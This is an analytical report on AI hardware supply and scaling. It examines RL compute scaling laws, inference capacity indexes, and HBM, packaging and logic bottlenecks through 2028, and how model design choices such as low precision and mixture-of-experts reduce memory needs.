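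How much capability a faster run buys depends on the scaling law for reinforcement learning. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure one. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling the run approaches, and C is the compute spent so far. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run has made half the gain at C_mid, two thirds at twice that compute, 80% at four times and 91% at ten times.

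The ceiling is the main difference from pretraining. Pretraining loss also has a floor, but current models are still approaching it at a steady rate. A shortage that halves the compute would greatly harm a run near C_mid but do very little harm to one close to its ceiling. Developers can raise the ceiling, though. Khatri and colleagues found that many details of the method mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling, but that a larger model or longer attempts, both of which take more memory, raised the ceiling itself.

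Extrapolated from the early stages of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, the curve predicted the run's results well. This is good evidence that a developer can forecast one run with a fixed method, but much weaker support for forecasts of the whole industry, because developers keep changing their models, tasks and methods, and each change can bring a new ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues measured C in GPU-hours rather than FLOP. An hour that a chip spends mostly waiting for memory counts the same as an hour when it is fully busy, so C_mid depends on the hardware as well as the method. The same run would reach its halfway point in fewer hours on chips with twice the memory bandwidth. The Chinchilla law, by contrast, predicts the same loss for a given model and text on any chip.

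### The Inference Performance Index

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built the Inference Performance Index by estimating how much of a fixed set of agent workloads each chip can handle, expressed as a number of GB300s. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 by this measure. It has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s, so a forecaster who compared the chips by FLOP/s would underestimate the GB300's advantage tenfold.

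Faster links explain some of this. On Li's index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an ordinary eight-chip server, though the two have the same silicon. Dividing 25 by 1.9 leaves a factor of about 13 for memory, precision and faster arithmetic together.

Memory could account for much of that. The table below is a separate calculation for Kimi K2.6, using servers with eight chips each. It assumes that each user has a 128,000-token conversation, that the server fills its memory with their caches, and that it reads all of its memory once for each new token at datasheet speed:

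| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory left for caches (GB) | Users | Output (tokens/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 1 | 140 | 31 | 1,300 |
| H200 | 1 | 628 | 140 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 1,036 | 231 | 9,600 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 1,804 | 402 | 11,200 |

The H200 produces 3.7 times as much output as the H100, although it uses the same logic die and has only 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. Most of the gain comes from memory capacity, because the model's weights fill almost 80% of the H100 server's memory and leave little room for users' data. The B300 produces 8.6 times as much output as the H100, but for a small model with short conversations, the gain would be closer to the 2.4-fold difference in their bandwidth.

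Lower precision helps in two ways. The GB300 does arithmetic on 4-bit numbers three times as fast as on 8-bit ones, while the H100 has no faster 4-bit mode. For work that needs no more than 4-bit precision, the GB300's arithmetic speed advantage over the H100 is 7.5-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Lower precision also frees memory on any chip. If Kimi K2.6 had 8-bit weights, they would take up 1,000 GB and would not fit on the H100 server. The H200 server would have room for 28 users instead of 140.

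The gains from memory, links and precision interact, so the 25-fold advantage can't be split neatly among them. For example, extra memory capacity helps most when the weights nearly fill the old chip's memory, and using 4-bit weights changes how much of that memory they fill.

Other tests also find large advantages, but of widely varying size. In *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Mujtaba reports a 20-fold lead over the previous generation in a benchmark that counts how many agents a system can support. On AgentX, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 produces up to 15 times the H200's output per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and up to 80 times for Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). Model size may explain the difference. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 1,400 GB of memory, more than an eight-chip H200 server has. NVIDIA also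 picks the most favourable points for its "up to" figures.

Like any single score, Li's index depends on which models and conversation lengths are chosen. It is of little use for pretraining, where FLOP/s is still a reasonable measure. It also measures performance per chip rather than per dollar. Faisal reports that, in preview results, Amazon's Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much AgentX work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300.

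A chip's capacity to serve agents can also vary greatly with how long their users will wait. In a November 2026 test described by Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each request got only 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five simultaneous requests, each got 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804.

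### Agentic capacity and 8-bit compute

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales data to get the 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity for running agents. 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of it became, on average, about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

If each type of chip keeps the same score, that improvement has to come from companies buying newer systems with more memory, faster links and 4-bit arithmetic. A company gains from switching from eight-chip servers to racks only once, so the improvement can't continue for long without further advances of the same kind. The next generation may provide some. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user, though the advantage is likely to be much smaller at lower speeds.

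The 4.6-fold figure also has all the weaknesses of the index. If Li had chosen smaller models or shorter conversations, the old chips would have scored better and the growth would have looked slower.

### Token demand and supply

Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than any of these estimates of supply. In May, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processed had grown about tenfold in a year, as had the estimated total for all providers. It expected the supply of tokens for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. The ratio of demand to supply would then rise 2.9-fold a year, or 2.2-fold using Li's estimate of 4.6-fold supply growth.

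It is harder to tell whether demand has already overtaken supply. All providers together processed about 5 billion tokens per second. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, about 560 million of those would be output. The world's GB200s and GB300s could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests, about 36 times as many. At that ratio, demand would take more than three years to catch up.

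Widespread use of agents could push demand above what the chips can produce. Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's software engineers would use if everyone who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, and got between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000-token inputs, the chips could produce only 500 million, an eighth of the upper figure. The estimate extrapolates from two companies, and for one of them it relies on a spending limit rather than actual use. Some engineers also use much more than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has been doubling roughly every month.

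Token counts don't distinguish a small model from a large one, and the surplus looks smaller for models bigger than Kimi K2.6. Companies also use many of their chips for training and experiments. By May, Anthropic had cut quotas at busy times, which suggests supply was tight for at least one leading company.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of inference, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. The cost of completing a task nevertheless stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The size of the quality-adjusted fall is uncertain. The estimate was 0.73 log points a year, but dropping benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49.

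## Which component limits the supply of AI chips

Companies that want to sell more tokens need more chips, and every chip needs logic dies, HBM and time on a packaging line. The number of chips that manufacturers can finish depends on which of these runs out first:

chips = min(logic supply / logic per chip, HBM supply / HBM per chip, packaging supply / packaging per chip)

Suppose there is enough logic for 10 million chips, enough packaging for 8 million and enough HBM for 6 million. Manufacturers can finish only 6 million chips, so HBM is the binding constraint. 50% more HBM would be enough for 9 million chips, but output would rise by only a third, to 8 million, because packaging would run out.

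The formula compares amounts, not growth rates. A calculator from a Stanford course sets the growth rate of computing supply to the lowest of the growth rates for chips, memory, energy and networks. That shortcut works only if every input is already in full use. In the example, logic could grow more slowly than HBM for some time before it limited the supply of AI chips.

Analysts rely on indirect signs to identify the limiting component, because nobody outside the industry can test what an extra shipment of HBM would do. The most useful sign is the share of a component's supply that already goes into AI chips. If the share is small, chip designers can get more by outbidding phone makers, but if it is close to 100%, they have to wait for new factories. Unused stocks of other components, or customers offering to pay for a supplier's factory, also suggest that a component is the limit.

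### How much of each component AI chips use

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of each component the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. The *Methodology* for a later version of the data gives slightly lower figures. The last column, calculated from the later figures, shows how much the four could have grown by taking all the existing supply.

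| Component | Share in March estimate | Share in later estimate | Growth possible without new capacity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advanced logic | about 12% | about 10% | tenfold |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | about 87% | 15% |
| HBM, by value | over 90% | about 90% | 11% |

A tenfold increase in AI's use of advanced logic isn't realistic because it would leave none for phones or laptops, but AI chip designers clearly had room to get more by outbidding other customers. For packaging and HBM, nearly all further growth had to come from new capacity.

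To get these shares, Epoch AI first uses company revenue to estimate how many chips of each type the designers sold. It counts the components as used before the sale, because a chip typically goes into packaging about eight weeks before it is sold. It then multiplies the number of chips by the amount of each component per chip and adjusts for packaging failures. If 95% of packages work, for example, each finished B300 takes 303 GB of HBM instead of 288, because the memory in a failed package is lost.

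Components in unsold chips count too. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which held as much HBM as 340,000 B300s. Epoch AI has to guess how far along Nvidia's half-finished chips were, and assumes that 70% had reached packaging, with a range of 55% to 82%.

The last step is to divide by total supply, which suppliers mostly don't publish. Epoch AI calculates the supply of logic from TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of TSMC's year-end capacity. For HBM, it uses Micron's estimates of the whole market, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Measuring HBM in dollars gives more weight to the newest and most expensive memory, which AI chip designers buy.

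The two sets of estimates differ mostly because the later one has larger totals for supply. In March, Epoch AI counted supply from the earlier period when manufacturers made 2025's chips, which included part of 2024, when capacity was lower. This gave 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, while the later figures imply about 640,000 and 3.8 million. Dividing the same number of AI wafers by the larger logic total would lower AI's share of logic wafers from 12% to about 10.5%.

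Other analysts get similar results. TrendForce's figures put the four designers' share of HBM at 95% by value, compared with Epoch AI's 90%. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. These checks are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its packaging capacity figures from SemiWiki and TrendForce and also compares its results with theirs. None of these uncertainties is nearly large enough to close the gap between 10% and 90%.

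### From packaging to memory

The quarterly figures show when the bottleneck moved:

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 98% | 64% |
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 99% | 85% |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 84% | 97% |

In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers were using practically every CoWoS wafer TSMC could process. TSMC's monthly capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. By the second quarter of 2025, the four designers' share of capacity had fallen to 83%.

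The packaging shortage eased for some chips but not others. TSMC has several versions of CoWoS, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips need a newer one called CoWoS-L. Epoch AI cites industry reports that inventory of the older CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed in short supply. Averaging supply across both versions can hide a shortage of the one that the best chips need.

The four designers used only about two thirds of the HBM supply in 2024. The rest was also in demand, because Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM ahead of American export controls. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. Once that demand collapsed, the American designers took over the supply and soon needed nearly all of it. HBM may therefore have been scarce in 2024 as well, but AI designers could still take a larger share of it from other buyers.

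The quarterly shares are rougher than the annual ones. Small changes in timing would change the packaging figure for early 2025, and the HBM figure for late 2025 depends heavily on Nvidia's inventory. For all of 2025, Epoch AI's simulations give about a 5% chance that the four designers' estimated use of HBM exceeds the total supply, which is impossible and would indicate an error in the data. Executives' statements also support the order of events. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out in the earlier period. In December 2025, according to Epoch AI, a Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

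HBM also became a larger part of what a chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13% to 14%. With plausible errors in all the component cost estimates, the 63% could be anywhere from 54% to 73%. HBM's share would have risen even without a shortage, because a B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100, so the increase alone is not evidence of one.

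### Why HBM is slow to expand

Making more HBM requires new factories. Semiconductor plants take at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI. Some of the machines have lead times of more than 18 months, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Losses during stacking reduce output further.

Memory makers also have reasons not to build as fast as they could. Shortages in their industry have repeatedly led to overbuilding and then to a collapse in prices. IDC (2026), a market research firm, finds that the major producers are deliberately limiting growth in volume in favour of advanced products and profit. If AI companies cut their orders in 2028, the owners of the new plants would bear much of the loss. This may be why some customers have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's new production lines, including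 the lithography machines.

The faster way to make more HBM is to switch wafers to it from ordinary memory, which is possible because HBM consists of DRAM. HBM takes nearly three times as much wafer area as DDR5, the standard memory in current computers. If that ratio holds for each gigabyte, the 288 GB in one B300 takes as much wafer area as about 860 GB of DDR5, enough for more than 50 laptops with 16 GB each. HBM also competes for cleanroom space and packaging equipment, as DQ India's *HBM has broken the memory cycle* explains.

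According to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, SK Hynix has gone furthest in this direction, and its profit margins have risen. The change has raised the prices of phones, cars and games consoles.

HBM is a less rigid limit than one might infer from its 90% share, because manufacturers can convert ordinary memory lines to produce it. AI chip designers can outbid laptop makers for memory wafers, as they can outbid phone makers for logic wafers. But each conversion makes ordinary memory scarcer and more profitable, which reduces manufacturers' incentive to convert more. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory alongside their HBM.

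### Price limits and quantity limits

Economists distinguish between a price limit, where buyers could get more of something but choose not to pay for it, and a quantity limit, where nobody can supply more in time at any reasonable price. In 2025, advanced logic was closer to a price limit, while HBM was closer to a quantity limit, at least over a year or two.

The amounts of money involved support this. The four designers' component spending, in billions of dollars, was:

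| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Advanced logic | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

Buyers paid several times these production costs for the finished chips. Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 add up to about $60 billion spent on AI chips, while the components that went into production that quarter cost $17.4 billion. Total AI investment is larger still because it also includes networks, buildings and power. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected it to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

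If component spending grew as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, it would reach about $123 billion, an eighth of that trillion. Doubling the price of all the HBM would then add around 7% to total investment. Buyers on this scale could easily afford that, so the supply of memory, rather than its price, limits how many chips they can get.

Prices still matter to a forecaster who starts from budgets. When supply can't grow, prices rise until some buyers drop out. HBM prices jumped in early 2026, and Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% by May. Anyone who converted 2026 budgets into compute at 2025 prices would have overestimated how much compute those budgets could buy.

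### Growth in compute and bandwidth

Despite these shortages, the world's supply of AI computing power has grown very quickly. How quickly depends on whether the figure describes all the chips in existence or only the new ones:

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Total compute of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
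| Total memory bandwidth of all AI chips | 4.1-fold | Since 2022 |

The first two rows are consistent with each other. According to Epoch AI, the compute of new chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, before slowing to 2.5-fold a year. After a surge like that, the total keeps growing faster than the additions for a while, because it started so small. In an illustration that starts with one unit of compute in 2022:

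| Year | Added during the year | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 7 | 7.0-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

The total's annual growth gradually falls towards 2.5-fold. In the illustration, the total grows 6.5-fold from 2025 to 2027, whereas extending the historical trend of 3.3-fold a year would predict 11-fold growth. The additions are a better guide for forecasts than the total because they respond first when the supply of components changes.

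The bandwidth figure is comparable with the first row, since both are totals. Total bandwidth has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year and total compute by 3.3, so the world's chips have gained about a quarter more bandwidth per unit of compute each year. Comparing 4.1 with 2.5 would greatly exaggerate the difference. Some of the gain comes from the switch from H100s to H200s, because the H100-equivalent, the unit of compute in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, measures only a chip's peak 8-bit operations.

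This growth hasn't ended the memory shortage, because buyers prefer chips with more memory, so demand for HBM has grown too. Two B300s contain as much HBM as three B200s, but the three B200s would have 50% more total arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Yet by late 2025 the B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales, presumably because the extra memory per chip is useful for serving long conversations.

The amount of compute that a given supply of HBM allows therefore depends partly on how much memory buyers want per chip. If buyers cared only about FLOP/s, chipmakers could spread the same HBM across more chips, as long as there was enough logic and packaging.

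AI chip designers can no longer get much more HBM by taking a larger share of the market. Their spending on HBM rose 2.6-fold in 2025, while the whole market grew only 1.9-fold, because their share rose from 66% to 90%. By the end of the year it had reached 97%, so their supply can now grow only about as fast as the market. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates suggest that the market's growth slowed during 2025. The market was 2.6 times as large in the first quarter as a year earlier, but only 1.5 times as large in the last quarter. Chinese stockpiling had inflated the figure for late 2024, so the real slowdown was probably smaller.

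### The outlook for 2027 and 2028

Packaging capacity should continue to grow quickly. Analysts estimate that TSMC's capacity will be 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026. *科技行业：2027年AI增长能见度上升 AI智能体进一步推动CPU／存储需求* (王, 2026), a research note from the brokerage BOCOM International, forecasts 220,000 by the end of 2027 and 270,000 by the end of 2028. Capacity would have to double in 2027 to match that forecast, which would be faster growth than in 2025, but some of the jump may come from analysts counting different things.

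Most forecasts for memory are more pessimistic. In September 2026, Intel's chief executive warned that the shortage could worsen in 2027 (Fan (2026), in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). Supply-chain sources told the same trade publication that it would intensify into 2028 because cloud companies are buying supply in advance (Han (2026), in *Nvidia's AI ramp deepens memory squeeze*). IDC expects the shortage to last beyond 2027 in important parts of the market, and SK Hynix has mentioned 2030.

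These forecasts mostly describe memory in general, not HBM alone, and they probably rely on many of the same suppliers and customers. Suppliers also benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign long contracts. The construction schedules are more concrete. CSIS doubts that SK Hynix's new plants will relieve the shortage before late 2027, and Supply Chain Connect, in *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*, expects Micron's new plants to open in 2027 or 2028. Supply could therefore improve noticeably in 2028. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility of excess capacity later.

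Advanced logic could become the next bottleneck. AI chips used about twice as many advanced wafers in 2025 as in 2024, while total shipments grew by about half. If both rates continued, AI's share of shipments would rise from 10% in 2025 to about 28% in 2028. But TSMC's shipments may not keep growing that fast, and if they grew by only 20% a year, AI's share would be close to 60% by 2028. Outbidding other customers would then be much harder.

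The newest chips also need the scarcest kind of logic. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 all use TSMC's 3 nm process, which accounted for little more than a third of advanced wafers in 2025. Apple probably used more of those wafers than all four AI designers combined. By the third quarter of 2026, Chen was reporting shortages of both advanced logic and packaging.

Nvidia's guidance gives a rough idea of how much all these limits reduce its sales. According to 王, Nvidia expects revenue to grow by more than 70% in its 2028 fiscal year (mostly calendar 2027) and estimates that demand would at least double without supply limits. At these minimums, Nvidia would sell about 15% less than it could. The true gap may be larger or smaller, because both figures are minimums. Revenue also includes the effect of higher prices, and Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as strong. Still,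 a 15% shortfall in a year of 70% growth would delay the chips by only a few months.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Forecasters did not overlook packaging and memory before the shortage. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, identified them as the main limits on chip production and judged that logic wafers were unlikely to be one. Its assumptions about growth turned out to be too low:

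| Quantity | Epoch AI's 2024 report | Later estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 (wafers a month) | 33,000–35,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| CoWoS growth in 2025 | 60% | 70–90% |
| HBM growth per year | 45–60% | 94% in 2025 |
| Advanced logic growth per year | 5–20% | about 50% in 2025 |

Only the packaging rows compare the same measure, and there TSMC clearly beat its plan. The 94% figure for memory is in dollars, so it includes price increases and a shift to more expensive memory, while the 45% forecast was for volume. The logic figure is based on TSMC's wafer shipments, which can grow faster than capacity as idle production lines fill up.

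Based on these assumptions, the report projected that production of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. AI designers' use of logic wafers, the closest later measure, roughly doubled in 2025, at the top of that range.

The report then calculated the largest training run that chip production would allow by 2030. The median was 9 × 10^29 FLOP, using 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The report assumed that a single developer would own 10% to 40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of its share for training. If the developer owned 25%, a run on 100 million H100-equivalents would require a world total of about 500 million.

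By the end of 2025, designers had sold about 20 million. That total roughly tripled in 2025, and it would have to grow 1.9-fold a year to reach 500 million by the end of 2030. Growth has so far been well above what the median projection requires, even though packaging or memory was scarce for the whole period. It could still fall below 1.9-fold before 2030, because investment can't keep rising at its recent rate indefinitely and other buyers have little HBM left for AI designers to take.

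The report was less successful at predicting the order of the bottlenecks. It expected packaging and HBM to expand at similar rates and converted that growth directly into numbers of GPUs, which works if each GPU needs the same amount of both. But designers increased memory per chip much faster than arithmetic speed. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM per H100-equivalent of compute, while a B300 has 115 GB. A forecaster who assumed the H100's ratio would overestimate by 44% the B300 compute that a given supply of HBM could support.

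### Counting AI agents from HBM shipments

Some of Epoch AI's newer forecasts start from memory instead of FLOP. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run at once. They began with projected HBM shipments because they consider HBM the bottleneck:

number of agents = (HBM shipped / HBM per GB300) × agents per GB300

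Dividing HBM shipments by the HBM in one GB300 gives the number of GB300-equivalents. An agent here is one continuous session of a model such as those behind Claude Code.

With today's most capable models, the hardware could run agents for as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. That is about 33 million to 167 million agents running nonstop, since each would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. These figures compare only hours worked, but agents can work much faster than people, and the quality of their work varies.

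The projection is an upper limit for several reasons. It assumes enough logic and packaging for all the HBM, which may not hold in 2027 if advanced logic becomes scarcer. Li and Bye also warn that data centres may not be ready in time for the chips, and companies use many of their chips for training instead of for agents.

Demand is also uncertain. If companies used only 20% of the hardware for paying customers and charged current prices, they would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would probably have to fall substantially for customers to use that many agents, and Li and Bye acknowledge that supply may exceed demand.

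That possibility is hard to reconcile with forecasts of a memory shortage lasting to 2028 or beyond. Both could be right for a time, because companies order memory long before they know how much their customers will use. But if customers don't pay for enough work by the agents, chip orders will fall, and HBM could stop being the binding constraint even if no new factories are built.

The estimated number of agents depends much more on the choice of model than on the supply of HBM. A quarter less HBM would mean a quarter fewer agents, while switching from the most capable models to DeepSeek V4 Pro raises the number 11- to 57-fold. Developers can also make models more efficient without waiting for new factories to be built.

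## How far models and systems can economise on memory

A chip factory can't make up for missing HBM with extra logic dies, but the people who design and run models can use less memory if they accept more arithmetic, more engineering work or a slightly worse model. Economists call this substitution. If these trade-offs are small, a memory shortage does little harm to capability. They usually grow with each further saving, though, so the harm depends partly on how much memory developers have already saved.

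### Choosing a model with two budgets

A developer with a compute budget C and M bytes of memory for the model's weights has to solve this problem:

minimise L(N, D), subject to 6ND = C and bN ≤ M

L is the loss from the Chinchilla formula, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the bytes per parameter. If the compute-optimal model fits into M bytes, the memory limit changes nothing. Otherwise the developer trains the largest model that fits, with N = M/b parameters, and spends the remaining compute on more text. The loss is then

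L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Extra compute shrinks only the last term, so the loss can never fall below E + A/N^α.

Suppose the limit is 445 billion parameters, which is the optimal size for 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The corrected Chinchilla constants give:

| Compute (multiple of 2 × 10^25 FLOP) | Training tokens | Reducible loss with the limit | Reducible loss without it | Compute needed for the same loss without the limit |
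|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.5 trillion | 0.084 | 0.084 | 1× |
| 10 | 75 trillion | 0.060 | 0.055 | 6.2× |
| 100 | 750 trillion | 0.050 | 0.037 | 17× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.043 | 0 | 42× |

The limit wastes 38% of the compute at ten times the budget and 83% at a hundred times. These percentages depend only on the exponents α and β, not on the size of the limit.

The formula also gives the extra compute needed to shrink the model further while holding the loss steady. At the optimal size, making the model 1% smaller takes almost no extra compute. At ten times the compute budget, each 1% cut in size takes 1.3% more compute, and at a hundred times it takes 4.4% more.

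Leading developers are not close to a hard memory limit on model size. The 4.7 trillion parameters that would be optimal for 2 × 10^27 FLOP take up 2.35 terabytes at half a byte each, about a ninth of the memory in a GB300 rack. Memory instead constrains model size through serving cost, which weights raise mainly because they take space from users' KV caches and chips have to keep rereading them.

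### Training smaller models for longer

The Chinchilla formula gives the model that takes the least compute to train, even if it takes a lot to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the loss and minimises total compute over the model's life, 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use).

If a model will process 10 trillion tokens in use, the most compute-efficient way to match the quality of a Chinchilla-style 30-billion-parameter model is to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. Training the smaller model takes 29% more compute, but the total for training and inference is 28% lower at this level of use, and the weights need less than half the memory.

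Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to check whether small models keep improving on so much text. Their smallest, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger ones at up to 1,000. But formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of the extra text. The third row of the table above, at about 1,700 tokens per parameter, is therefore probably too favourable to the limited model, even if that much new text existed.

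Developers have already used much of this saving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. A dense model trained at that ratio has 22% of the compute-optimal number of parameters and wastes about half its training compute. Mixture-of-experts models waste less because their optimal ratio is higher.

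### Fewer bits per parameter

Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the cost by training 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that low precision makes a model behave as if it had fewer parameters. If all its numbers have P bits, the effective count is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

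where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because the weights, the cache and the intermediate results each lose some accuracy. Assuming that the cost of arithmetic is proportional to the number of bits, Kumar and colleagues calculated that 7 to 8 bits is best for training at any compute budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

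These figures depend on the training method. *QuEST* (2025) used a different method to train stable models with as little as 1 bit per number, and found that about 4 bits was best.

Low precision works less well in small models trained on a lot of text. When Kumar and colleagues rounded the weights after training, the damage grew with the ratio of tokens to parameters. Past a certain point, more training text made the rounded model worse. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports a similar limit when training uses low precision, and larger models could be trained on more text before reaching it. A developer therefore can't simply add the saving from a smaller model to the saving from fewer bits.

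Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of weight memory between more parameters and more bits per weight. Because of its form, their formula favours the fewest bits whatever data it is fitted to. It multiplies the number of parameters, N, by 1 − e^(−P/γ), where P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a fitted constant. This factor is not cubed, because only the weights have low precision. When memory is fixed, N is proportional to 1/P, so the result is proportional to the factor divided by P, which falls as P rises, whatever the value of γ.

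Their tests of finished models are better evidence. They trained three models that need roughly the same memory, and the 1-bit model did best on tasks that require writing an answer. The effective sizes below come from their fitted formula:

| Precision of weights | Parameters | Effective parameters | Arithmetic per token (16-bit model = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit | 4 billion | 4.0 billion | 1 |
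| 4-bit | 12 billion | 8.7 billion | 3 |
| 1-bit | 31 billion | 9.7 billion | 7.8 |

For a given amount of memory, storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 more than doubles its effective size. Going from 4 bits to 1 adds only another 12% and requires 2.6 times the arithmetic. Models such as Kimi K2.6 already store their weights in 4 bits, so only the smaller gain remains for them.

### Experts and loops

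A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many groups of parameters, called experts. This saves arithmetic, but every expert has to stay in memory because the next token may be sent to it. Kimi K2.6 does about as much arithmetic per token with its weights as an ordinary "dense" model of 32 billion parameters, but its weights take up 500 GB, compared with 16 GB for the dense model.

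Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* that mixture-of-experts models can be better than dense ones even when memory is the limit. For the same total number of parameters, a mixture-of-experts model uses fewer of them per token, so the same training compute covers more text. In a test with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal training compute, models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than a dense model and needed 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token at inference, respectively.

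Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a scaling law to more than 280 models and calculated the best number of experts for different budgets:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB of memory | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

If compute grows while memory stays fixed, dense models eventually outperform sparse ones. By then the model has been trained on so much text that more would hardly help, and it gains more from using all its parameters on every token. The largest model in the experiments had only 5 billion parameters, so the bottom rows are extrapolations. They also assume 16-bit weights and a cache of only 16,000 tokens.

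Another way to get more from a fixed number of parameters is to run each token through the same layers several times. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, fitted a law that includes this looping. Each pass adds to the model's effective size, but by less than the one before:

N_eff = N_active + k₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/k₂))

R is the number of passes and N_loop is the number of parameters in the repeated layers. The gain can't exceed k₁ × N_loop, however many passes the model makes. Both k₁ and k₂ are larger in models with more experts, because a token can be routed to different experts on each pass. For a training budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the law predicts that the best configuration is 8 experts and two passes with 3 GB of weight memory, and 16 experts and one pass with 10 GB.

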